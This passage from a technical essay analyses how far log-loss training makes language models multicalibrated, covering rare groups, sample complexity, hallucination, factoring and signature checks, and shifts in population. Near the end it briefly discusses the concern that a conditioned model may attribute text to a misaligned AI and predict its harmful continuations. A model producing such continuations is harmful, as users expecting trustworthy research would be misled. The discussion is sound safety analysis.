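A direct test would start with base models of many sizes, trained on the same text with log loss alone. For each model, researchers would pick an event such as "the next token is a number" and add up the model's probabilities for the tokens in it. They would then train auditors of several sizes on new text to predict the model's error from the context and the model's probability for the event. Finally, they would measure the average β each auditor achieves on a third sample of text.

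Such an experiment can show whether training gets close enough to the minimum loss for the theorem proved by Błasiok and colleagues to apply, but it can't refute the theorem. Suppose an auditor with 1,000 nodes achieves β = 0.05. Patching the event's probability then lowers the model's log loss by at least 2β² = 0.005 nats per token. If training a model with 1,001 more nodes lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats per token, that larger model must be at least 0.004 nats per token above the minimum for its size.

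As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for base language models. The closest measurements are of semantic calibration on four question sets, which covered base models but only broad groups. Finding a large error with an auditor would be conclusive for that model, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because training might miss an auditor that could detect one.

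## How much protection is left for rare contexts?

Hansen and colleagues left out every group with less than 0.5% of the data, but many contexts in text are far rarer. A minor programming library or an unusual disease may account for one token in a million. A single word is often enough to recognize such a context. But log loss is an average over all the data, so even a large error in a rare context barely changes it. Błasiok and colleagues warn that protection weakens as groups get smaller.

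The definition of multicalibration shows how fast it weakens. Suppose a predictor is multicalibrated up to γ, and its average error in a group of mass μ is b. The auditor that marks the group has an average of μ · b, so the definition guarantees only that

|b| ≤ γ/μ.

With γ = 0.01, the average prediction can be off by up to 10 percentage points in a group with 10% of the data. In a group with 1% of the data, it can be off by up to 100 points, so there is no guarantee.

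### A sharper bound from the best patch

For a model that minimizes loss, the bound γ/μ is too pessimistic. As shown earlier, the best patch shifts every prediction in the group by b and lowers the squared loss by μb², more than the μ²b² that the general loss-reduction lemma guarantees.

Log loss works the same way. Adding s to every logit in the group lowers the expected loss by at least

sμb − s²μ/8,

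which is largest at s = 4b, where it equals 2μb² nats. If no patch of this kind can lower the log loss by more than ε nats, then

|b| ≤ √(ε/(2μ)).

The group's own calibration error has the same limit if the auditors can also take the prediction as input. The patch then raises the group's predictions where they are too low and lowers them where they are too high.

For ε = 0.001, the two bounds compare as follows, with γ set to the tolerance that the general lemma gives for this ε, √(ε/2) = 0.022:

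| Group's share of the data | Largest error by γ/μ | Largest error by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1% | no limit | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | no limit | 0.71 |
| 0.01% | no limit | no limit |

The sharper bound stops limiting the error when the group's mass falls to ε/2, or 0.05% here. In a group with 0.01% of the data, a model could give a probability of 1 in 22,000 to an event that always happens. This adds 10 nats of log loss to each case in the group, but only 0.001 nats to the average over all the data.

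The bound is close to exact for predictions around 0.5 and loose for extreme ones. Suppose a model gives an event a 1% chance throughout a group, and it happens 11% of the time. Raising the prediction to 11% lowers the loss on the group by 0.169 nats per case, over eight times the 0.02 nats that 2b² guarantees. So log loss protects better against treating something fairly common as nearly impossible than against confusing 45% with 55%.

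A context is rare here if it makes up a small share of the data, even if it appears many times. A context that accounts for one token in a million still supplies ten million tokens in a corpus of ten trillion, which may be plenty to learn from. But this argument limits the error there to 10 percentage points only if no patch can lower the loss by more than 0.00000002 nats per token, and nobody can measure a model's distance from the minimum loss that precisely.

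A developer who knows which group matters can raise its share of the training data. If repeating the group's texts raises that share from 0.01% to 1%, the limit on the group's error falls to 0.22 for the same ε, but the model is also more likely to memorize repeated texts. For groups named in advance, Błasiok and colleagues suggest collecting more data, adding informative features or changing the architecture.

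### When many small groups are wrong together

The bound applies to one patch at a time, so the model can be wrong about many rare groups at once. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 equally common topics. An event always happens in half of the topics and never happens in the other half, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5 everywhere. Every prediction is off by 0.5, yet correcting a single topic lowers the log loss by at most 0.001 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0007 nats, which is below 0.001 nats.

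A patch for all 1,000 topics would gain 0.693 nats, but it would have to store which topics belong to which half. If that takes more nodes than the auditors have, the guarantee doesn't cover the patch. If the topics share some feature that predicts the event, a small patch can correct them all, and the relevant mass is then their combined mass.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a bound that does limit the total error over many groups. It uses the excess loss, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the true probabilities given both the input and the group. In nats, the calibration error in a group of mass μ is at most

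2 · √(excess loss/(2μ)).

This is twice the earlier bound, with the excess loss in place of ε. The average error over all groups, weighted by their mass, is at most 4 · √(excess loss/2), however many groups there are. An excess loss of 0.001 nats would limit the average error to about 0.09, even with a million tiny groups. In the example with 1,000 topics, the excess loss is 0.693 nats, which gives a limit of about 2.4, too large to be useful.

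A language model's excess loss is unknown but probably much larger than the gain from any small patch. With an excess loss of 0.1 nats, the bound for a single group limits the error only in groups with more than 20% of the data. But if no suitable patch gains more than 0.001 nats, the patch-based bound limits the error to 0.22 in a group with 1% of the data.

The square root weakens both bounds, because a small excess loss can come with a much larger calibration error. Liu and colleagues show that the square root in their bound is unavoidable. They construct data on which a model fitted to n samples has an excess loss of order 1/n but, with constant probability, a group calibration error of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, an excess loss of 0.0001 can come with a calibration error of 0.01.

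They also tested ordinary training on census data about income and on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The models were fairly close to calibrated on many groups, including some defined by combinations of features.

### The cost of finite data

The bounds so far have used the expected loss, as if data were unlimited. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives the number of independent samples that multicalibration requires in the worst case. Here ε is the target calibration error instead of a difference in loss. For every group, the expected calibration error within the group times the group's mass must be at most ε.

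Multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Calibration without groups takes about 1/ε², because a learner can estimate the overall rate of the outcome and predict that rate for every case. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a million samples for multicalibration and 10,000 for calibration without groups.

The proof constructs a problem in which a multicalibrated predictor can't take this shortcut. There are about 1/ε equally common inputs, numbered so that the true probability rises in small steps. A hidden adjustment of about ε moves each probability up or down. Any single prediction is then too high for the inputs up to some number and too low for those after it. Weighted combinations of a small number of groups can approximate every such dividing line, so the groups can reveal nearly every error.

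A multicalibrated predictor must therefore get the individual probabilities right to within about ε on average. Estimating one probability that closely takes about 1/ε² samples, and there are about 1/ε probabilities to estimate, so the total is about 1/ε³ samples. With ε = 0.01, this means roughly 100 inputs with 10,000 samples each.

A learner that restricts its predictions to K values can achieve the same rate. Its rounding error is about 1/K, and its sampling error over n samples is about √(K/n). With a million samples and 100 values, both are about 0.01. By the same measure, the original patching algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ samples to reach an error of ε, or 10^14 samples for an error of 0.01. The new learner's predictor chooses partly at random among its values, and whether a predictor without randomness can do as well is an open question.

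The extra factor of 1/ε appears only when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. A fixed list of g groups divides the data into at most 2^g cells, and a learner can estimate the rate in each cell separately, which brings the dependence on ε back to 1/ε². However, 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million cells.

These numbers are much larger for rare groups, because the definition doesn't divide the error by the group's share of the data. To guarantee a calibration error of at most 0.1 inside a group with 1% of the data, ε has to be 0.001, which takes about a billion samples. For a group with 0.01% of the data, it takes about 10^15. These sample sizes are for a guarantee that covers all groups at once on the hardest data. Estimating the outcome rate in one known group to within 0.1 takes about 100 cases from that group, or about a million samples in total if its share is 0.01%.

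The number of groups matters much less, because it enters the upper bound only through its logarithm. A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^160,000 possible settings, so it can mark at most that many different groups. The natural logarithm of that number is about 111,000, so for ε = 0.01 the bound is about 10^11 samples. Developers train base models on more tokens than that, although neighboring tokens are not independent samples. So a shortage of data doesn't rule out multicalibration at this tolerance. But the theorem concerns a special learner with unlimited computing time, and it doesn't show that log-loss training achieves multicalibration.

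*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, August 2026) extended the result to predictions of several linked quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay in hospital. Calibrating the variance alone can be impossible. If one patient always stays one day and another always stays two, each has a variance of 0, but the two together have a variance of 1/4. A predictor that gives both patients the same variance is wrong either for each patient or for the pair. Predicting the mean as well separates the two patients, because their means differ.

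For k at least 2, k linked quantities require about 1/ε^(k+2) samples. The hard problem now has a grid of about 1/ε^k inputs, each of which still takes about 1/ε² samples. For the mean, variance and skewness with ε = 0.01, the total is about 10^10 samples. Lu and colleagues also cite an exponent of d + 2 for predicting the averages of d quantities together. The probabilities of all tokens in a vocabulary are averages of this kind, so jointly calibrating whole next-token distributions looks infeasible. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly doubt that training could calibrate all of a model's answer probabilities together.

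### Why text contains so many rare things

Word frequencies follow a power law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 1, the thousandth most common word appears a thousandth as often as the most common one. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that words that are individually very rare together make up a substantial share of the text.

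As a result, a large sample contains many items that occur only once. The share of the sample made up of these items estimates the probability that the next item will be new. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and it works because an item removed at random from the sample is missing from the rest exactly when it occurred only once.

More data reduces this share slowly. In a sample of m items, those that occur once mostly have a probability near 1/m. Under the power law these have ranks around m^(1/α), so there are roughly that many of them, and their share of the sample is proportional to

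m^(1/α − 1).

With α = 1.5, a thousandfold increase in data cuts the share to a tenth. With α = 1.11, it only halves the share.

Cao and colleagues used this formula to predict how the drift in generated text, described earlier, changes with scale. In their simplified account, when a model writes a token that appeared only once in training, the text that follows becomes more random. The drift should then shrink at the same rate as the share of tokens that appeared only once.

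They compared this prediction with measurements on base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy calibration error is the difference between a model's average entropy per token on its own text and its average log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues fitted an exponent to the change in this error with model size, assuming that training data grows in proportion:

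| Text | α for words | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error by a factor of 10 takes 10^10 times as much data. At −0.13 it takes about 50 million times as much, and at −0.35, the exponent for code, it takes about 700 times as much.

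The measurements support slow improvement on ordinary text more strongly than they support the explanation for it. Three kinds of text are too few to establish a relationship between exponents. The newer families also improved equally fast on Wikipedia and stories, although the formula predicts a difference. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families scale better because their developers added a late training stage on cleaner, less varied text, but most of these developers haven't published the details. The error also concerns text that follows the model's own output, so it doesn't directly measure next-token probabilities after rare human text.

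Developers can suppress the drift by making unlikely tokens even less likely when the model writes. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature or using an instruction-tuned version reduces the entropy but raises the log loss on human text. They proved that a correction doesn't have to raise the log loss if another model can predict how random the rest of a text will be after each candidate token. Their procedure requires a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so it isn't practical.

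### Rare sentences in an artificial language

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested models on an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they could compute the true probability of any sentence. They then trained new GPT-2 and LSTM models on a million sentences from this language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 other sentences.

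The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. To find which sequences received too much probability instead, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to sentences, such as swapping two tokens or deleting one. The models gave the heavily edited sentences too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement leveled off before the error disappeared.

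Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average shortfall in log probability is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. Rarer sentences also tend to be longer, so part of their larger shortfall may come from small per-token errors adding up. The more informative result is that the errors persisted even in a new model with the same architecture as the network that defined the language. That architecture could represent the true probabilities, so the remaining error came from limited data and imperfect training, not from a lack of capacity.

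These experiments used small models and little data by 2026 standards, so the size of the errors doesn't carry over to current models. But the experiments show that errors can be uneven in the way the group-mass bound allows.

### Facts seen once

False statements about obscure facts might look like evidence that a model's probabilities are wrong in rare contexts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that correct calibration can produce them. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from other facts. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that

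hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

A hallucination here is a plausible but false statement. Calibration applies to the information in a text rather than its tokens, so statements that the model generates with probability z must have an average frequency of z in natural text.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data give a birthday that appears only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of birthday statements in new text will give birthdays that never appeared in training. A calibrated model has to reserve about 20% of its probability for these unseen birthdays. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model can't tell which is right, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to false statements.

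If the model in this example gives each date a probability of 1/365 for a person it has no information about, its probabilities are calibrated rather than overconfident, but a date drawn from them is almost always wrong.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover responses to prompts and models that can answer "I don't know". Their version needs only the total probability above a threshold to be right, rather than full calibration. Log-loss training should achieve this, by the rescaling argument described earlier.

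However, the bound by group mass limits that argument for a rare type of fact. If birthdays make up 0.1% of the data and no patch gains more than 0.001 nats, the total for birthdays can still be wrong by up to 0.71. This is more than the 20% in the example, so the loss alone wouldn't force the model to hallucinate about birthdays at that rate or guarantee that its confidence in them is right.

In practice, models may do better than this because obscure facts resemble one another. Questions about any one person's birthday are rare, but questions about little-known people are common as a group. A model that can distinguish this group can learn to spread its probability over many answers, even for a name it has never seen. Base models are well calibrated on SimpleQA, which is consistent with this explanation.

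## What can be relied on in contexts the model cannot recognize?

If nothing the model can compute separates a group of texts from the rest, that group gets no protection, even if it makes up half of the data, because the model can't apply the patch that would correct its probabilities there. The model may be unable to recognize the group because the text lacks the necessary information, because the information takes too much computation to extract, or because the training data contains no such texts.

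### When the text lacks the information

Suppose a shop's website has thousands of copies of the review "Works great, arrived on time", and sellers paid for 20% of them. After each review, a moderator adds the label "paid" or "genuine". A model that sees only the review should give "paid" a probability of 20%. The ground truth f* is also 20%, because the text is the same every time. Neither a larger network nor more reviews of this kind would improve the prediction.

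The 20% is reliable for these reviews as a whole, as long as the share of paid reviews stays the same. If sellers later pay for 60% of them, the text will look the same and the model will still give 20%. Adding the reviewer's history to the prompt might help, because the model would then have a different input with a different true probability.

### When extracting the information takes too much computation

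A sentence that lists the prime factors of a number is fully predictable once the number is known. Cao and Vempala's example is a prompt that asks for the factors of an eleven-digit number. A computer can find those almost instantly, so a harder example is a 2,048-bit number (about 617 digits) that is the product of two random primes of about 308 digits each.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher set the public record of 896 bits in September 2026, using Claude and idle GPUs. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that monitors the record, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number with the best known conventional method is about 35 billion times harder. Checking an answer is easy by comparison, because it takes only one multiplication. *RSA-896*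 (Weis, 2026) gives the record number and its two factors, so anyone can do the check.

Suppose the training text contains many sentences of the form "The smaller prime factor of m ends in 3", each with a new 2,048-bit number m that is the product of two large primes. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, and the last digit of m doesn't narrow down the answer. For example, if m ends in 7, its factors end in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9, in either order, so the smaller one can still end in any of the four digits. A model that gives each digit 25% is therefore right on average, and nobody knows an efficient way to identify a group of numbers on which it is wrong. But each m has only one correct digit, so the true probabilities are 0 and 1, as in the hidden halves example, except that here the answer is determined by arithmetic instead of an unknown rule.

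Now suppose the model has to write out both factors. If it gets the digit frequencies right but can't factor m, it will write a plausible number of the right length. Even a random prime of the right size would have a chance below 1 in 10^304 of dividing m.

Cao and Vempala point out that a program can easily generate such sentences if it chooses the factors first. It picks two random primes, multiplies them, and writes the sentence with the product in front, so its output has exactly the right distribution. A language model has to write m before the factors, and its probabilities depend only on the text so far, so it can't choose two primes in advance and keep them hidden while it writes their product. If the training text had the form "p × q = m" instead, the model would only have to multiply.

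Their formal result assumes that no efficient algorithm factors such products more than 1% of the time once the numbers are long enough. Under that assumption, the statistical distance between the text of any efficient language model and the real text is eventually at least 0.99. This distance is the largest advantage any test can achieve in telling the two apart. One such test multiplies the two factors and compares the product with m. Real sentences always pass, while the model's continuations of a given m pass at most 1% of the time. Their theorem on generated text avoids this obstacle only by allowing the network enough time to try every continuation.

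In the factoring example, the model's probabilities are spread over many digits, so a reader can at least tell that the model doesn't know the answer. When the unrecognized group is small, the probabilities can look confident instead. A digital signature is a number attached to a document. Only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but anyone can check it with a public key. Checking a typical RSA signature takes about 17 multiplications of 617-digit numbers, each followed by a division to find the remainder. An ordinary program can do this easily, but a language model that has to predict the next token immediately may not be able to.

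Suppose 1% of the signatures in the training text are forged, and a note after each document records whether its signature is valid. A model that can't do the arithmetic needed to check a signature assigns "valid" a probability of 99% for every document. Its probabilities are calibrated, but when a signature is forged, it gives the correct note a probability of only 1%. The user can't tell from these probabilities which signatures are forged.

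### How the boundary moves with size

A larger network could learn to check the signatures, and would then assign "valid" a probability of nearly 100% for genuine documents and nearly 0% for forged ones. Both models would be calibrated, but their probabilities would differ greatly for every forgery.

By the network-size theorem, a network with ten times as many nodes can be protected against auditors about ten times as large, for the same tolerance. Błasiok and colleagues consider this a strong guarantee once the auditors are large enough to express interesting groups. It helps less with factoring, where even a network a thousand times larger would gain little on a problem 35 billion times harder than the current record.

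Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found two cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so a sufficiently good algorithm could break even the longer keys.

A model with enough nodes to recognize a particular group may still not learn to do so. In the signature example, learning to check signatures would reduce the loss by 0.056 nats per note, the entropy of an event with a 1% chance. If such notes make up one token in a million, the average loss falls by only 0.000000056 nats per token, so a model can be very close to the minimum loss without learning to check signatures.

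### When the context lies outside the training distribution

The definition of multicalibration uses averages over the training distribution. A context with zero probability under that distribution does not affect these averages, so the theorems guarantee nothing about a model's probabilities there. For example, two models can agree on all training contexts, have the same loss and pass every auditor, yet in a context that never occurs in training, one can give an event a probability of 1% and the other 99%.

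It isn't always obvious which contexts the model cannot recognize. Nearly every long prompt is a new sequence of words, but the guarantee applies to groups of texts rather than individual ones. A new recipe for lentil soup belongs to the group of recipes, and if new recipes resemble the old ones, the model's average probabilities should be about as accurate for them.

A newspaper page dated 2035 is harder to classify. If the training data ends in 2026, it contains no real newspapers from 2035, only science fiction, forecasts and typing errors with that date. A model may have well-calibrated probabilities for how such texts continue. Real newspapers from 2035 are a different population, and the training loss does not measure the model's error on them. Models often extrapolate sensibly to new situations, but that depends on how they generalize, which the theorems about minimizing loss do not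 cover.

The three obstacles call for different remedies:

| Obstacle | Larger model | Fuller prompt | Training text from the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text lacks the information | No help | Helps if it supplies the information | No help |
| Extraction takes too much computation | Helps if it is large enough and training finds the method | Helps if it supplies an intermediate result, such as one prime factor | Little help without more computation |
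| The context is absent from training | No guarantee | No guarantee | Helps |

### Conditioning as reweighting

A user rarely cares about all the text a model was trained on. They may care about medical questions or texts from one country, where the model's errors may differ from its errors overall. Moving to such a population means giving some inputs more weight than they had in training and others less.

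Let w(x) be the share of input x in the new population divided by its share in the training data. Suppose that the new population contains no inputs that were absent from training, and that the probability of the outcome given x is the same in both. Writing E′ for the average over the new population, we have

E′[y − f(x)] = E[w(x) · (y − f(x))].

The right side has the form that multicalibration limits, except that w can exceed 1. If W is the largest value of w, then w(x)/W lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as an auditor. If the protected class contains this auditor, the average error in the new population is at most

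W · γ.

For calibration in the new population, the class must also contain the products of w(x)/W with functions of the prediction that lie between −1 and 1. The same bound then applies to the expected calibration error there. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a general theorem of this kind, under which a predictor remains multicalibrated to some extent after the population changes.

To condition on a group of mass μ, we set w to 1/μ inside the group and 0 outside, which gives the bound γ/μ from the previous section. So if small auditors can recognize a condition, the guarantee still holds but weakens as the condition gets rarer. The guarantee no longer holds if no protected auditor comes close to marking the condition.

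An auditor c that only approximates the weighting still gives a bound,

W · γ + E|w(x) − W · c(x)|.

Suppose a condition covers 10% of the data, and the best auditor misses 5% of the matching texts and wrongly marks an equal number of others. Together these errors involve 1% of the data, and W is 10, so the second term is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Even with a tiny γ, the average prediction under this condition could be off by about 10 percentage points.

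### Using one predictor for many populations

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, developed this idea for statistics. Their motivating example is an analyst with medical records from one hospital who wants to estimate average outcomes at many others. The usual method estimates a propensity score for every new hospital, which is the probability that a patient with features x comes from the original hospital rather than the new one. The analyst then uses this score to reweight the original patients so that they resemble the new ones. With equal prior odds, the weight for a patient with propensity score e(x) is

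(1 − e(x))/e(x).

Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on the original data and average its predictions over the new hospital's patients, without needing to know those patients' outcomes. They call a predictor universally adaptable if this estimate's error is never much larger than that of the best reweighting from a chosen class. They prove that a predictor has this property if it passes auditors that correspond to those reweightings. In their experiments, the single predictor was competitive with separate propensity scores.

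Researchers commonly fit propensity scores with logistic regression. The weight is then e raised to a weighted sum of the features, which a fairly small network can approximate over a limited range. Minimizing loss over large networks would therefore plausibly protect against many ordinary changes in population, although this assumes that training gets close to the minimum.

Kim and colleagues use "multicalibration" to mean the weaker property of multiaccuracy, which is enough for estimating an average. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach to making individual predictions and quantifying their uncertainty in populations unavailable during training.

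### Estimating how common something is

The same method applies when researchers use a language model to measure how often something occurs in a collection of texts. Suppose 80% of their labeled texts are speeches and 20% are social media posts. Immigration comes up in 25% of the speeches and 50% of the posts, which is 30% of the labeled texts overall. A predictor that gives every text a 0.3 probability of mentioning immigration is calibrated on these labeled texts.

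In another country, the collection consists of 20% speeches and 80% posts. If the frequencies within each type are the same, 45% of the texts mention immigration, but the predictor still gives an average of 30%. The weight w is 0.25 for speeches and 4 for posts, so the matching auditor gives weight 1/16 to speeches and 1 to posts. On the original data, its average is

0.8 × (1/16) × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.0375.

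Multiplying by W = 4 gives 0.15, the full error in the new country, so checking with this auditor would have revealed the problem before anyone used the predictor there.

Researchers often correct for a classifier's known error rates instead. Suppose a classifier makes no false alarms and detects 90% of the relevant speeches but only 60% of the relevant posts. On the original collection it detects 80% of all relevant texts. In the new country it flags 28.5% of the texts, and dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of about 36%, still well below the true 45%. The correction fails because the overall detection rate depends on the mixture of speeches and posts. A predictor with the right average for each type gives 45%.

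Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, prove that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased estimates under changes of this kind. In their simulation, standard methods became more biased as the populations diverged, while the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment in different US states and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. But they warn that the calibration data should cover the main features by which the populations may differ. In the example above, multicalibration would not protect someone who never recorded the type of text and whose predictor couldn't infer it.

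These results also depend on the outcome having the same probability given x in both populations. If 70% of posts in the new country mentioned immigration instead of 50%, the true rate would be 61%, and no reweighting of the original texts could reveal it.

*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained on Californian data overestimated mean personal income by 8.0% in Massachusetts, 14.0% in Texas, 23.2% in Oregon and 28.6% in Alabama. Some of this error may come from differences in who lives in each state, which reweighting can address. But people with the same job and education may also earn less in Alabama than in California, and Californian data alone can't show how much less, however well a model fits it.

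A language model that passes an overall calibration check may still be miscalibrated under some conditions of interest. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk, 2026) found that calibration commonly varied with the input across twelve models and four benchmarks. Corrections fitted to particular regions of inputs reduced some errors better than isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which adjust confidence without looking at the input. With labeled cases, a user can at least find such regions and correct the model's confidence in them.

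### Language models as predictors under chosen conditions

Hubinger and colleagues' proposal to condition language models on well-chosen text depends on this kind of transfer. The aim is often to condition on a fact about the world, such as who wrote a text, but the model conditions only on the words in the prompt.

Suppose people on a forum ask whether a sore throat needs antibiotics. Doctors advise against them in 90% of their replies and laypeople in 30%. If doctors write 10% of the replies, a calibrated model assigns a probability of 36% to advice against antibiotics. A user who wants a doctor's opinion might start the reply with "As a doctor". But if only 40% of the people who write this are doctors, and the rest answer like other laypeople, the correct probability after those words is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%. This is lower than the 90% for actual doctors because the model predicts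 what follows the claim to be a doctor, whether or not the claim is true.

Reweighting the prompts can't fix this when doctors and impostors write the same words, because the answer depends on something absent from the text. If doctors have a recognizable style, a longer example of it could raise the probability toward 90%. This depends on whether the model can detect the style and whether the user can imitate it.

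A prompt can also describe an event that never happened. Suppose a researcher invents a news report about a worldwide halt to AI development and asks the model to continue with a review of the safety research done during the halt. A small model that can't tell invented reports from real ones may treat both much the same. A larger model may recognize the report as invented, perhaps because it contradicts other news, and continue it as satire or fiction usually continues. Its probabilities are then more accurate for the text it received, but less useful to the researcher. Better calibration on recognizable groups can therefore make prompting with invented reports stop working.

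Hubinger and colleagues worry in particular that a model might attribute a text to a misaligned AI and predict what that AI would write. Multicalibration doesn't rule this out. If small auditors can distinguish AI-written text from human text, a multicalibrated model's probabilities are right on average for each kind, including the probabilities of any harmful continuations in the AI-written text. If the auditors can't distinguish them, the model's probabilities may average over both kinds of author. The user wanted the work of a trustworthy human researcher, and neither result provides it.

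*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different kind of predictor, called Scientist AI. It would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own. Asking whether a statement is true, instead of how a text continues, avoids confusing being a doctor with claiming to be one. But if training scores the answers with a proper loss, the same limits apply to them. Scoring also requires questions with answers that somebody can check. Many of the questions people would most want such a system to answer, such as whether a new AI design is safe, may not resemble any that have been checked.

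### Is protection against small tests enough?

One can argue that errors nobody can recognize do little harm. Suppose a small network could compute a user's decisions from the text and the model's probability, and the loss from each decision lies between 0 and 1. Then, by the reasoning from the umbrella example, the user's actual average loss differs from the average computed with the model's probabilities by at most γ. No other rule that a small network could compute can do much better than treating the probabilities as true. Someone who can't check signatures loses little by relying on the 99%, because they couldn't have picked out the forgeries.

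This argument also accounts for high stakes, up to a point. If accepting a genuine document is worth 1 and accepting a forgery costs 1,000, a 1% risk of forgery is enough reason to reject every document. But the tolerance grows in proportion to the stakes. Suppose a forgery costs 80, and the model gives a 1% chance of forgery when the real rate is 3%. This error of 2 percentage points reverses the decision, because accepting a document appears to gain 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19 on average but actually loses 2.40 − 0.97 = 1.43.

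The tolerance grows again when the condition is rare. If costs can vary by up to B and the condition covers a share μ of the training data, the general bound on the error in average cost is Bγ/μ. With B = 80, γ = 0.001 and μ = 0.01, the bound is 8, which is several times the value at stake in most of the user's decisions.

The reassuring argument also assumes that the cases a user meets arrive in the same proportions as in training. A forger can send only forged documents. The model still gives each one a 99% chance of being valid, and a user who relies on this accepts them all. The very simple rule of rejecting every document would now do much better. The guarantee that no small rule does much better held only for the original mixture, so it does not protect the user from an opponent who can recognize the exceptions that weak tests miss and choose which cases the user sees.

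The reassuring argument seems mostly right for routine questions on familiar subjects, provided that training came close enough to the minimum loss. It is much weaker for proposals that use language models to predict the results of safety research under conditions that have never occurred. The user chooses those conditions because they are unusual, and a mistake could have very serious consequences. Under an ordinary condition, the user could collect a hundred cases with known outcomes and would probably notice an average error of 15 percentage points, but no such cases exist for a world in which AI development has stopped.
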